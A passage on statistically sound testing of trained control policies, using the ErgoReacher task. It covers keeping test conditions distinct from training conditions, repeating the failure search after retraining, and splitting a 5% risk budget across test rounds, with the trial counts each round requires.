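Fresh conditions also have to differ enough from the training conditions. If a policy trained at 0.200 times the default gain, testing it at 0.201 almost repeats a training condition. Drawing the final set at random from the whole deployment distribution avoids the problem, but a fixed list of extremes can be used up. The ErgoReacher plan has 256 combinations in which each of the eight parameters is either low or high. A tester who expects to retrain could set half of them aside before the first test, or change the test values for each round.

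The search for failures also needs repeating. A retrained policy may fail where the old one was safe, and a failure predictor built from the old policy's records could steer the search away from those new failures.

If the policy fails the final test, the tester adds its failures to the repair set and draws a new final set. Each further round gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. To keep the total risk of passing a bad policy below 5%, the tester can allow a 2.5% risk in the first round and halve it in each later round. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more then takes 368, 437 and 505 trials without a failure in the first three rounds, instead of the 299 per round needed at a 5% risk.
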